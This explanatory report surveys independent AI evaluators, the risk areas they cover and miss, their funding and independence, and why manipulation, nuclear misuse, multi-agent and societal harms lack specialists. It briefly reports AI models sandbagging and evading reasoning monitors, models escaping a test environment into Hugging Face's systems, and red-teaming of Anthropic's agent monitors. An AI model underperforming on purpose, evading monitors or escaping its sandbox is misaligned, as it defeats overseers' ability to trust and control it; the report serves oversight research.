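# AI risk areas with no specialist independent evaluator, and why they lack one

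## Third-party evaluators and the areas they cover

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the most capable general-purpose models and test them before release, partly to learn whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. They publish part of the results in a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards. Governments also test models, as do a small number of private organisations that belong to neither a developer nor a state. These third-party evaluators have concentrated on a few dangers: help with biological weapons, cyber attacks, models that act on their own for long stretches, and models that deceive the people who oversee them. Far fewer look at manipulation, nuclear and radiological misuse, the behaviour of many AI agents together, the use of AI to gain unchecked power,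 or harm to society at large.

### What an evaluation measures

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation broadly, as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that operate them. Verification is the narrower task of checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power used in training. Outsiders do little verification today, partly because companies seldom make claims precise enough to check.

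An evaluator can test a model's capability (what it can do), its propensity (how often it does it) or its efficacy (whether what it does works on the target). For lying, capability is whether the model can write a convincing falsehood, propensity is how often it misleads users who didn't ask for one, and efficacy is whether users believe the falsehood and act on it. Capability and propensity tests need only the model, but efficacy tests also need people or a substitute for them.

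*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a paper that the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published before taking its present name in February 2025, sets out the main evaluation methods. The cheapest of these is an automated question set, in which a second model grades the first model's answers against a rubric written by experts. In an agent evaluation, testers give the model software tools and a task with many steps. In a common cyber security format, the model scores if it finds a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In expert red teaming, specialists try to extract dangerous help from the model, which tests it in depth, but each scenario is usually run only once.

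Uplift studies come closest to measuring how much a model improves a person's ability to cause harm, compared with the tools that person already has. Testers give one group the model and another group only an internet search, then compare how well they do on a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. Such studies are slow. UK AISI allowed a few days for automated tests and several weeks for a full evaluation, which it reserved for models that had already produced a worrying result.

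A low score is hard to interpret under any of these methods, because it may reflect a weak model or a weak tester. Better prompts, extra tools or further training can bring out abilities that a simple test misses, and UK AISI conceded that it was far from being able to claim it had reached the limit of what a determined attacker could extract. Brundage and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour an evaluator finds is only a lower limit on the worst the model could do. Models can also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag without detection when testers pushed it to evade the monitors that read its reasoning. Test results therefore depend partly on the tester's skill, which comes from doing the same sort of test on one model after another.

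Developers use the results to make decisions under their safety frameworks, which are published rules stating which severe risks a developer tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cyber attack under its own framework, the level at which a model with suitable tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The framework requires safeguards for such a model even inside the company, and OpenAI paused internal work that did not yet comply.

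### Who runs the tests, and why independence matters

Developers do most of the testing. They know their models best and have the most computing power to test them, but they also want to release them. Brundage and colleagues describe the pressure this puts on a company's safety staff to narrow a test's scope or sign off early to meet a launch date. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a January 2025 paper on how to divide the work between companies, governments and outsiders, lists this conflict of interest among the main problems when companies assess their own models.

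Government institutes are the largest outside testers. UK AISI has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has far fewer resources. Both have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. They belong to an international network of such institutes, which completed its first good-practice guidance for third-party evaluators in 2026 (UK AISI, 2026).

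The private organisations are small. METR, which tests how well models act on their own, has somewhere between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests for deception, has 15 to 20. Brundage and colleagues guess that all the non-profits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people full time on the safety of leading models. (Their paper and UK AISI's both count government institutes as third parties. The narrower sense, which leaves states out, is more useful for asking who is missing, since a ministry and a charity choose their subjects for different reasons.)

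The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) presents the view of AI developers, who make up the forum's membership, on what they gain from outside evaluators. Outsiders can confirm a company's result by repeating the test or reviewing its design, study the same question with different methods, or supply expertise the company lacks. The forum expects this expertise to help most in highly specialised or classified areas, and adds that few organisations can do such work rigorously and securely. The public also benefits, because a favourable finding is more credible when it comes from someone who isn't selling the model.

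Financial auditing shows how that gain can be lost. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen risked losing those fees if it displeased Enron, and it could be auditing arrangements it had helped to design. Brundage and colleagues see a similar risk in AI, where philanthropy and payments from developers fund most assessment organisations.

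An evaluator that no one owns can still depend on developers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers largely decide what outsiders assess, who does it, who pays and what the public gets to read. OpenAI's own account of its external testing, *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), partly supports this. It includes contract extracts that require assessors to get written approval before publishing, which OpenAI says is to protect confidentiality and ensure accuracy. OpenAI also offers every assessor payment that doesn't depend on the result, though some decline it. METR takes no money for this work and accepts only access to models and free use of them, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It still depends on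 developers for that access, which they can withdraw as easily as they could withhold payment.

Outside testers also have little time, seldom more than a few weeks and often only days. Most work through the same kind of interface that a paying customer uses. Developers have begun to give evaluators more access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the two occasions on which evaluators worked inside a company. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI after its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the company Hugging Face's systems. The evaluators could not query the model involved. The heads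 of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host evaluators with access like an employee's, and the head of Anthropic has committed to an ongoing arrangement. However, Kalkar and colleagues already report friction over what the evaluators may publish.

### What makes an evaluator a specialist

Many organisations have tested a model at some point, but a specialist evaluator for a risk area meets three stricter conditions. It is independent, meaning it is not part of a developer or a state. It has a standing team with its own methods for that area. It tests leading models, and the results reach people who are still deciding on a release, a safeguard or a legal duty.

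Outsiders can rarely see how much an evaluator's result influenced a developer's decision. If the evaluator had access to the model before release, or the system card includes the result, that is a reasonable sign that the result had some influence.

METR clearly qualifies as a specialist independent evaluator for autonomous action. Its page lists fifteen evaluation reports, from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. It produced twelve of them in partnership with the model's developer, either OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which took no part.

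Irregular, a security company, evaluates models' ability to carry out cyber attacks. It worked with OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra and ran three of its own sets of offensive tasks. One set, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of them (38%), while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Measuring a change like this takes a team that uses the same tests from one release to the next.

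SecureBio does the same for biology. Before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, it gave the model a mixture of harmless, ambiguous and high-risk biological requests. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model handled 99% of the harmless requests correctly but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best performers, which combine safeguards in the model with safeguards around it, refuse over 90%. SecureBio published this unflattering result about a company it also thanked for early access, which is some evidence of its independence.

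Apollo Research supplied the external tests for sandbagging in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6. It had a larger role for one developer a year earlier. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' tests for dangerous capabilities, lists Apollo's external evaluations as that developer's only tests for deception and scheming.

The conditions matter more in borderline cases, such as when a general research organisation wins a contract in a new area. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations, has funded two such groups, FAR.AI and Apart Research, to build manipulation tests for the EU AI Office, which enforces Europe's AI law on general-purpose models. Both groups are independent, and the Office clearly has decisions to make. But Apart's effort is a temporary, six-month task force. Either group would become a specialist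 in manipulation if it kept a team on the subject after the contract ended and continued to test new models.

A university group usually fails the last condition. It may create the best test in the field, publish it with results for current models, and move on when the doctoral student working on it graduates. Developers can then run the test themselves, which blurs the line between writing an evaluation and conducting one. The area gains a test, but nobody whose job is to run it on new models or notice when they have made it outdated. Some university teams do maintain their tests. One is Princeton's HAL, which helped found the AI Evaluator Forum, a coordinating body for outside evaluators, in December 2025. However, HAL compares the general performance of AI agents and doesn't specialize in one area of risk.

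Government laboratories have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. A nuclear weapons laboratory has permanent staff and knowledge that no private body may legally hold, and developers take its test results seriously. But it is not independent of the state. This matters in practice because governments publish little about their tests, choose risks that match national priorities, and can drop a subject when a minister changes. A government laboratory may still be the best tester available for some classified questions, and an area that has one is better off than an area with no evaluator at all.

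Commercial firms are now entering the field too. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has partnered with the consultancy Accenture to create a full evaluation practice, which may well grow into a standing team. Because the practice began as a joint project with Anthropic, whether it can count as independent of Anthropic will depend on who else hires it and what it is allowed to publish.

### Coverage by area

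The table applies these conditions to each area as of late 2026. "None named" means neither Brundage and colleagues' survey of evaluators nor OpenAI's account of its outside testing names a specialist in that area.

| Risk area | Specialist evaluator | Recent outside test | Other testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | SecureBio | GPT-5.6 Sol, before release (SecureBio's report) | Developers; UK AISI |
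| Chemical weapons | None named | Government tests | Developers, usually together with biology; UK AISI |
| Cyber attack | Irregular | GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI (Irregular's report) | Developers; UK AISI |
| Autonomous action | METR | Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 (METR's list) | Developers; UK AISI |
| Deception and sandbagging | Apollo Research | GPT-5.6 (OpenAI's system card) | Developers; UK AISI, on alignment |
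| Persuasion and manipulation | None named; thin | FAR.AI and Apart Research, for the EU AI Office | UK AISI, in its early programme |
| Nuclear and radiological misuse | None named; thin | Government tests | US nuclear agencies |
| Many agents together | None named; thin | None named | Academic research |
| Concentration of power | None named; thin | None named | Policy research |
| Harm to society at large | None named; thin | Scattered studies | Universities; developers, on some harms to users |

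An area may have a specialist evaluator even if *Frontier AI Auditing* names none. Most evaluators work under confidential contracts, and Google DeepMind often mentions outside testing without naming the testers. The paper's many co-authors also include staff of METR, Apollo Research and several other evaluators, who would know their colleagues well but might overlook a small group that studies, say, political manipulation and never attends the same meetings.

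The empty cell for chemical weapons means that no organisation stands out as the private specialist, although developers and UK AISI both test for chemical misuse. Companies often group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers under the single label CBRN, which can make all four areas look covered when only one is covered in depth. Brundage and colleagues list nuclear risk among the usual subjects of third-party assessment, but they count governments as third parties, so this could be true even if only states do the testing.

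Coverage is narrow even in the areas that have a specialist evaluator. Each area depends on an organisation of modest size, and the work is mainly for two American clients. Meta, Mistral and xAI have used outside assessors less consistently, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no third-party test of a Chinese model before its release. The specialists examine only some of the leading models, for a few weeks, on terms the developer has agreed to.

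The areas with specialist evaluators match those where developers ask for independent evaluation. OpenAI names biosecurity, cyber security, AI self-improvement and scheming as the key areas, and each has an established outside tester. Demand from developers may have led to these specialists, or developers may have based their lists on the expertise that already existed.

New laws also focus mostly on catastrophic risk. Several American states have taken up the idea of an independent verification organisation, a body that the state licenses or designates to check AI systems against set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues find that lawmakers envision these bodies examining leading models for catastrophic risk. Illinois, for example, will require large developers to undergo yearly outside audits for catastrophic risk from 2028. Kalkar and her co-authors work for organisations that want evaluation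 to cover everyday harms, so they have an interest in this finding, but the text of the laws supports it. The push for embedded evaluators has a similar focus. Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with the monitoring of a company's internal agents, the limits on what those agents may do, and the alignment of the models, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. All three would deepen the scrutiny of autonomy and deception without adding a new area.

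The areas with few evaluators have received some attention. UK AISI's early programme had a societal impacts team, which studied whether models could manipulate people's beliefs and later also covered criminal misuse and social destabilisation. OpenAI's card for Astra reports the company's own tests on self-harm and, for users under 18, on emotional reliance. Brundage and colleagues want audits to include what they call emergent social phenomena, such as addiction to AI. University researchers have also produced a large literature; *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* draws on 248 third-party sources. These areas still lack an outside organisation that studies the same question with each new model and is listened to by whoever makes decisions about that model.

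### Who pays for the evaluations in system cards

One study, *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026), has tried to measure the field as a whole. It links every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for leading models to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders. It covers 519 evaluations, about seven per card.

Developers did 68% of these evaluations themselves, which leaves roughly 166 from outside, or a little over two per card. The same few outside organisations work with multiple developers, and some receive money from the companies whose models they help to evaluate. These organisations' funding comes from the same small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The study finds that this concentration is significantly greater than chance would produce.

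The comparison with chance matters because, in a field with so few evaluators, any funder who supports several of them will seem to dominate. Concentration beyond chance suggests that funding reflects shared preferences or established relationships. If so, the interests of a few donors and companies could strongly influence which risks get a specialist evaluator. The finding does not establish this, since funders might support the same evaluators simply because those evaluators are good.

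The numbers also depend on what companies and funders disclose, a limitation noted in the study, and omissions could make the 68% too high or too low. When a developer doesn't mention an outside test, the field looks more internal than it is. Unpublished internal tests have the opposite effect. METR's reports on DeepSeek, which involved no company, would be counted only if a system card cited them. Funding links are probably the weakest part of the map, because they require a second disclosure, from the evaluator or the donor.

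The share of evaluations done by outsiders is also a poor measure of their share of the effort, because an automated question set that runs overnight counts the same as an uplift study that occupies a team for weeks. The headline figures pool every risk area, so they don't show whether the outside third is mostly in biology and cyber attack, as the table suggests, or spread more widely. The share does vary by area. It was 100% for deception at the developer whose deception tests all came from Apollo Research.

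The study recommends more transparency, a wider base of funders and stronger institutions to connect the parties. Its evidence is strongest for transparency. It shows that there are few funders, but not that more funders would produce a specialist evaluator in an area such as nuclear misuse. An area can lack a specialist for other reasons, and each reason leaves different evidence.

A risk area may have no specialist independent evaluator because the risk is low, in which case developers and governments should be leaving it alone too. The harm may be hard to measure, in which case those who try will get results too weak to settle any decision. The work may lack funding, in which case there will be sound methods in published papers but no standing organisation using them. Or it may lack customers, in which case evaluators will appear once a developer, a regulator or an insurer is ready to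 pay for the tests.

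## The view that the untested risks are low

The simplest explanation for a missing evaluator is that nobody needs one. Everyone who runs a testing team has to turn work down, and if the neglected risks are small, neglecting them is just good management. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Skilled testing effort is scarce.
2. People can rank risks by how severe the harm would be and how likely it is.
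3. Manipulation, nuclear and radiological misuse, multi-agent risk (harm from AI agents interacting), power concentration and harm to society at large rank below biological weapons, cyber attack, autonomous action and deception.
4. Evaluators are therefore right to give those five areas little attention.

Independent evaluators are scarce, with perhaps only a few hundred people outside the developers doing this work full time. Ranking risks is also ordinary practice in risk management, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites two standard guides that support it. The US government's AI Risk Management Framework calls for triage because organisations have finite resources. ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, recommends weighting each possible harm by its likelihood and allocating effort in proportion.

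There is also a good reason to test for sudden harms first. When a product does damage slowly, people have time to notice and the company has time to change it. An engineered pandemic allows no such correction, so testing before release is most valuable for harms of this kind.

The dangers that evaluators cover have also grown quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology or cyber security. In 2026 it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber attack. Moving Irregular's engineers from cyber testing to the study of emotional reliance on chatbots would have been a poor use of their time.

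### OpenAI's five criteria

Among developers, OpenAI states this reasoning most explicitly in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the rules under which it rated Astra. The framework's second version is dated 15 April 2025. In May 2026, when it published a companion document on its legal duties (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

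Under the framework, OpenAI tracks a capability closely if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the area contains a plausible threat model (an account of who would cause the harm and how) that ends in severe harm.
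- Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the same outcome using tools of the kind available in 2021. An outcome also counts as new if AI puts it within reach of a different sort of attacker, or makes it larger or cheaper.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It says it chose a high threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

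Three areas pass and become Tracked Categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyber security, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tests for these before each release the framework covers. It has also committed to working with third-party evaluators, where feasible, when it decides that a release needs deeper testing in one of these areas.

OpenAI also ranks risks within a category. It builds safeguards against both biological and chemical weapons but prioritizes biological tests, because the potential harm is greater, and uses the results as an indicator for both. This may be partly why no specialist evaluator for chemical weapons has emerged. The low-risk view fits this gap well, since OpenAI judged the chemical danger to be smaller and tested less for it.

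The table applies the criteria to the five thinly covered areas. OpenAI has given reasons for only two of them, persuasion and nuclear misuse, so most entries are the author's judgement.

| Area | Criterion it arguably fails | Reason | Whose judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion and manipulation | Severe | The harms fall outside the definition of severe harm | OpenAI |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Instantaneous; perhaps net new | Beliefs usually shift slowly, and propaganda is much older than 2021 | Author |
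| Nuclear misuse | Measurable | Full study requires classified information | OpenAI's reason; author's match to a criterion |
| Radiological misuse | Perhaps severe | OpenAI expects nuclear harms to be much greater | Author |
| Many agents together | Measurable; perhaps plausible | Testing one model may miss the harm, and the path to mass harm is hard to specify | Author |
| Concentration of power | Measurable; perhaps severe | Someone could seize control without mass deaths or a countable loss | Author |
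| Harm to society at large | Instantaneous | The damage builds up over years | Author |

Of the five criteria in this table, only plausibility concerns how likely a harm is, and it requires a causal path without setting a minimum probability. A risk can therefore fail the criteria for reasons unrelated to its size. If nuclear misuse fails because outsiders can't measure it, that supports an explanation other than low risk for the lack of an evaluator.

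OpenAI doesn't treat missing the criteria as proof of safety either. It keeps a second list, called Research Categories, for capabilities that miss the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. The list includes nuclear and radiological misuse, sandbagging, undermining safeguards, long-range autonomy, and a model's ability to copy itself and survive without help. Apollo Research tests for sandbagging and METR tests for autonomous action, so specialists can emerge even in areas that include capabilities that missed the criteria.

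### Slow and diffuse harms

A threshold built around sudden mass harm excludes slow harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dependence on chatbots caused one extra death a year for every 100,000 users. Among a billion users, that would be 10,000 deaths a year, well within OpenAI's definition of severe. The risk could still fail the last criterion, because the deaths would come one at a time and the company could change its product. Its absence from the list would therefore be little evidence that the harm is small.

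It also matters that OpenAI measures harm in deaths, grave injuries and dollars. A government that used AI to end competitive elections might cause few deaths and no measurable financial loss, yet most people would call the result a catastrophe. The result might also meet the second half of the last criterion, since citizens may have no feasible way to reverse it.

OpenAI's companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers harmful manipulation, all four CBRN dangers, and risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Another of the company's frameworks leaves manipulation out, so whether a risk is included depends heavily on how OpenAI sets each framework's scope. In the companion document, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from CBRN weapons, cyber attack and loss of control, but it says it is still in the early stages of working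 out how to assess manipulation, so it has not yet assessed that risk and found it low.

A better defence of the fifth criterion is that slow harms call for a different tool. OpenAI argues in the same document that monitoring after release suits many manipulation risks better than testing before it. A company can see an influence campaign's accounts, targets and repeated attempts in its usage records, but an evaluator with a new model cannot. This seems right for organised campaigns, and it would justify having few pre-release tests even if the risk were high, so the lack of tests is not evidence that the risk is low. But it doesn't explain why no outside specialist checks the monitoring.

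### Estimating a risk without tests

The claim that the thinly tested areas rank lower also needs evidence, which is scarcest where nobody tests. In cyber security, an estimate of risk can change within eighteen months. In April 2025 OpenAI considered none of its models Critical in any tracked area. It could revise that view because it and outside testers such as Irregular kept measuring. If models had improved as quickly at manipulating people or colluding with one another, no comparable series of results would have shown it.

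Someone who holds the low-risk view can reply that this argument proves too much, because nobody can test for every imaginable danger and people routinely rank risks without laboratory results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, partly supports this reply. It recommends combining several practices, including threat modelling, capability evaluations and incident reporting, according to a summary by IISD, a sustainable development institute. OpenAI also draws on literature reviews, market analyses, expert advice and investigations of past incidents, none of which requires a new test of a model.

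Threat models are most convincing when the main obstacle lies outside the AI. A would-be nuclear terrorist needs fissile material, which a chatbot can't supply. An analyst can say that with some confidence without knowing how much physics the model has learned. Manipulation has no equivalent obstacle, because the attacker needs only a persuasive message and a way to deliver it, and a better model provides a more persuasive message. A threat model for manipulation therefore has to include an estimate of how persuasive the AI is, which is what a test would have measured.

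Incident data have a different weakness. According to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the AI Incident Tracker, kept by MIT researchers, links more than 1,400 incidents to types of risk. Such records are useful for studying frequent, visible harms, such as fraud with faked voices, but less useful for studying manipulation, because people who have been manipulated may not realize it and so can't report it. Computer Weekly reports that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds malicious use, including influence and manipulation, "difficult to assess" because nobody has systematic data on how common or severe it is.

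Ranking risks by incident counts would also be hard to reconcile with the present division of effort, because it would probably put fraud and deepfakes near the top and biological weapons near the bottom. OpenAI notes that new kinds of severe harm may need significant safeguards before they first occur. That is a sound reason to test for biological weapons without waiting for an attack, and it applies equally to a collapse caused by interacting agents or an AI-assisted seizure of power.

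### How experts rank the risks

Expert judgement is the remaining way to rank risks without tests, and the largest recent study of it only partly supports the low-risk view. Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries for a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. The experts considered how much harm 24 types of risk might cause over a five-year period. For each type they knew well, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm, such as the global collapse of democracy.

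The panel estimated an 18.0% chance that power centralisation would lead to catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments added no new AI-specific safeguards. Weapons and cyber attacks got 21.0%, and dangerous capabilities, a category for what AI systems can do whether or not someone misuses them, got 21.5%. The 95% intervals for power centralisation (12.1% to 24.8%) and for weapons and cyber attacks (15.1% to 27.5%) overlap heavily, so the panel didn't clearly separate the two. Taken at face value, the rule of dividing effort in proportion to risk would give power centralisation, which no specialist evaluator covers, about six-sevenths of the effort that goes to weapons and cyber attacks.

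Experts may exaggerate the dangers they study, and these experts rated only the risks they knew. A separate question partly avoids this problem, because all 272 experts saw the full list and chose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyber attacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5% and disinformation and influence with 22.1%. Two of these three risks are in areas with no specialist evaluator.

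The results fit the low-risk view better for some of the other thin areas. Multi-agent risk was not among the five most severe. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence, ranked twentieth of 24 for severity, although it rose to eighth when the experts chose their top concerns. False information, meaning here errors that AI systems spread by accident, was in the top five for average severity. But its 12.8% chance of catastrophe was well below the figures for weapons and power.

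The study's categories are too broad to show how nuclear misuse or persuasion would score on its own. It groups nuclear and radiological weapons with malware, autonomous weapons and biological weapons, and persuasion with other dangerous capabilities, including deception and cyber offence. Both categories scored high, but either risk could account for much of its category's score or almost none of it.

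The percentages are probably too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people worried about AI may be more likely to join such a panel, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than forecasters with accurate track records do. They cite forecasting tournaments in which estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Those tournaments asked about much larger disasters (one used a threshold of 800 million deaths), so the gap between the two sets of estimates exaggerates the disagreement. The panel's financial threshold was also fairly easy to reach. Some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, and an expert who expected a $100 billion loss would have put it in the same category as a million deaths.

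The experts may have exaggerated some risks more than others, which would distort the ranking, and the ranking is what matters for dividing up scarce effort. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Slattery's *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a post announcing the study, wondered whether the probabilities would change much if they covered all sources of risk instead of AI alone. If they wouldn't, the experts may have been estimating the danger from all causes, not just from AI. That should inflate the estimates for power and inequality, which have many causes older than AI, more than the estimate for a cyber attack carried out by a model. Saeri and colleagues, however, think severe outcomes may be easier to picture for security risks than for gradual social change, which would have pushed the slower risks down the ranking.

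The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers the same subject less precisely. It groups risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. ASIS, an association of security professionals, quotes it as saying that understanding their severity and likelihood is "essential for effective risk management and governance". According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the report finds mixed effects on labour markets so far, with early signs of lower demand for easily replaced work such as writing and translation. It also finds that experts disagree widely about how likely humans are to lose control of AI systems.

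Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, yet evaluators have built two specialisms, autonomy testing and deception testing, around that risk. Similar uncertainty about manipulation or power can hardly be a sufficient reason to have no specialist evaluators for those risks.

A high ranking doesn't establish that an evaluator would help, either. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which safeguards work, and they trace the persistence of risks such as power centralisation partly to market structure, which safeguards on a model can't fix. With cost-effective safeguards in place, the estimated chance of catastrophe fell by nine percentage points for weapons and cyber attacks, to 12%, and by about seven for power centralisation, to 11%. Someone could accept that concentrated power is among the worst dangers of AI and still think that competition law will reduce it more than testing would.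 That argument questions the usefulness of testing but no longer assumes that the risk is low.

### What developers and governments would do

If these areas lacked a specialist evaluator because the risk is low, developers and governments, which know more than outsiders about what models can do and how people misuse them, would not be studying them either. A developer that paid for demanding studies of manipulation, or a state that assigned weapons scientists to test chatbots on nuclear questions, would be treating the risk as worth the expense.

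Some of what AI companies do is weak evidence of how dangerous they think a risk is. OpenAI wrote its companion framework to meet Californian and European rules, so its inclusion of manipulation may reflect those rules more than the company's own estimate of the danger. Voluntary choices are better evidence, but on manipulation they conflict. OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework*, while Google DeepMind included manipulation in its own framework. Fortune (2025) reported that some safety experts praised the clearer risk categories in OpenAI's 2025 changes, while others voiced concern.

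Better evidence may come from the Delphi study's team, which plans to compare the experts' level of concern with the responses that leading developers and other large companies describe in public documents. If companies voluntarily did expensive work in a thinly covered area, that would count strongly against the low-risk view. Inactivity would be harder to interpret, because a company that ignores an area may think it is safe or may have no test it trusts.

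## The view that the harms are hard to measure

On this view, manipulation or concentrated power may be very dangerous, but a developer or regulator could learn little about the danger by testing a model. A company with no test it trusts would gain little by hiring an outsider to run one, so nobody has built an organisation to do this testing.

The argument rests on the distance between a test score and a claim about harm. Four things must be true before a high score supports such a claim:

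1. The score reflects a real capability, not just familiarity with that kind of test.
2. The capability works on real targets, such as voters who already hold opinions or computer systems that someone defends.
3. It works at scale, on enough people or systems to do serious damage.
4. Society does not adapt in time, whether through warier users, better defences or new laws.

Uncertainty builds up along this chain. Suppose, as an invented example, that a test result implies harm to 1,000 people, and that the estimate behind each of the four steps could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 110 to 9,000, a factor of about nine in either direction. If all the errors lean the same way, the factor is 81. Such an estimate would be little help to a developer deciding whether to delay a release, and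 most tests don't produce one. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) concludes that current safety benchmarks fail to put probabilities on real-world hazards.

### Construct and ecological validity

In social science, a construct is a quantity that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. A test has construct validity if it measures the construct its designers had in mind. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains how to check this, using mathematical reasoning as an example. If several benchmarks measure that ability, models that do well on one should do well on the others (convergent validity). The scores should also separate mathematical reasoning from other abilities (discriminant validity).

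Manipulation tests have trouble distinguishing manipulation from legitimate persuasion. Someone who changes their mind after reading a model's message may have been convinced by a good argument or deceived, and a questionnaire about their opinion records the same change either way. To measure manipulation specifically, testers also need a way to tell whether the message distorted the reader's judgement.

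Even ordinary benchmarks have poor ecological validity, meaning that their test conditions do not closely resemble real use. Most access the model through a programming interface that few members of the public use, and *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports that a model's answers change with the means of access and with whether web search is available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a medical study in which models gave unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions despite strong benchmark scores.

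### Where the chain breaks in each area

Experimenters can test a model's ability to manipulate people by showing its messages to volunteers and recording whether their opinions shift. Scale and adaptation are much harder to study. Outside the laboratory, people also hear from friends, newspapers and rival campaigns, and they may forget the message within a week. A small shift in reported opinion is also weak evidence that a message would change someone's vote or persuade them to hand over their savings.

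Secrecy prevents outside evaluators from writing or marking the hardest test questions on nuclear misuse. A government laboratory can do both, but it can't let a volunteer build a weapon to see whether a model's advice works. An attacker also needs material to make a nuclear or radiological weapon, so a model's test score is a weaker guide to the harm it could cause.

A tester who runs many AI agents together has to guess which ones will interact in real use and what instructions and tools they will have, and there are too many combinations to test them all.

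Concentration of power is hard to measure because the danger depends on who controls a model and whether courts, soldiers and voters can still refuse to cooperate, neither of which a test of the model can measure. A model that could do the work of a thousand officials would be useful to an honest government and to the organisers of a coup, and it would get the same test score in both cases.

Harm to society at large is hard to measure because a small effect on each user takes time to become visible across a population. By then, nearly everyone may be using AI, leaving researchers with no unexposed group for comparison. Schools, employers and families will also have changed their habits.

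### Testing the model, its users and society

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed dividing evaluation into three layers: the capability of the AI system alone, its interaction with people, and its impact on wider systems such as the economy or public debate.

Their worked example was misinformation. A capability test measures how often a model gets facts wrong. An experiment with users shows whether they believe the errors, which depends on who they are and on whether the product labels AI content clearly. Whether public trust in the media then falls depends on social norms and on whether a country has fact-checking institutions.

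Weidinger and colleagues also collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they knew of up to October 2023. Most tested capability, and few studied users or society. Even harms with many tests were covered unevenly. Of the 83 evaluations of representation harms, such as stereotyping, 60 covered only text. The survey is three years old, but Kalkar and colleagues relied on it in 2026 to describe the state of the field.

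METR, Irregular and SecureBio mostly test capability, while manipulation and harm to society show up mainly in users and institutions. *Reality Check* (2025) similarly separates first-order questions, about what an AI system can do, from second-order questions, about the effects of people using it. Benchmarks answer first-order questions. Researchers who study people and organisations have mostly been the ones to study second-order questions, using their own methods.

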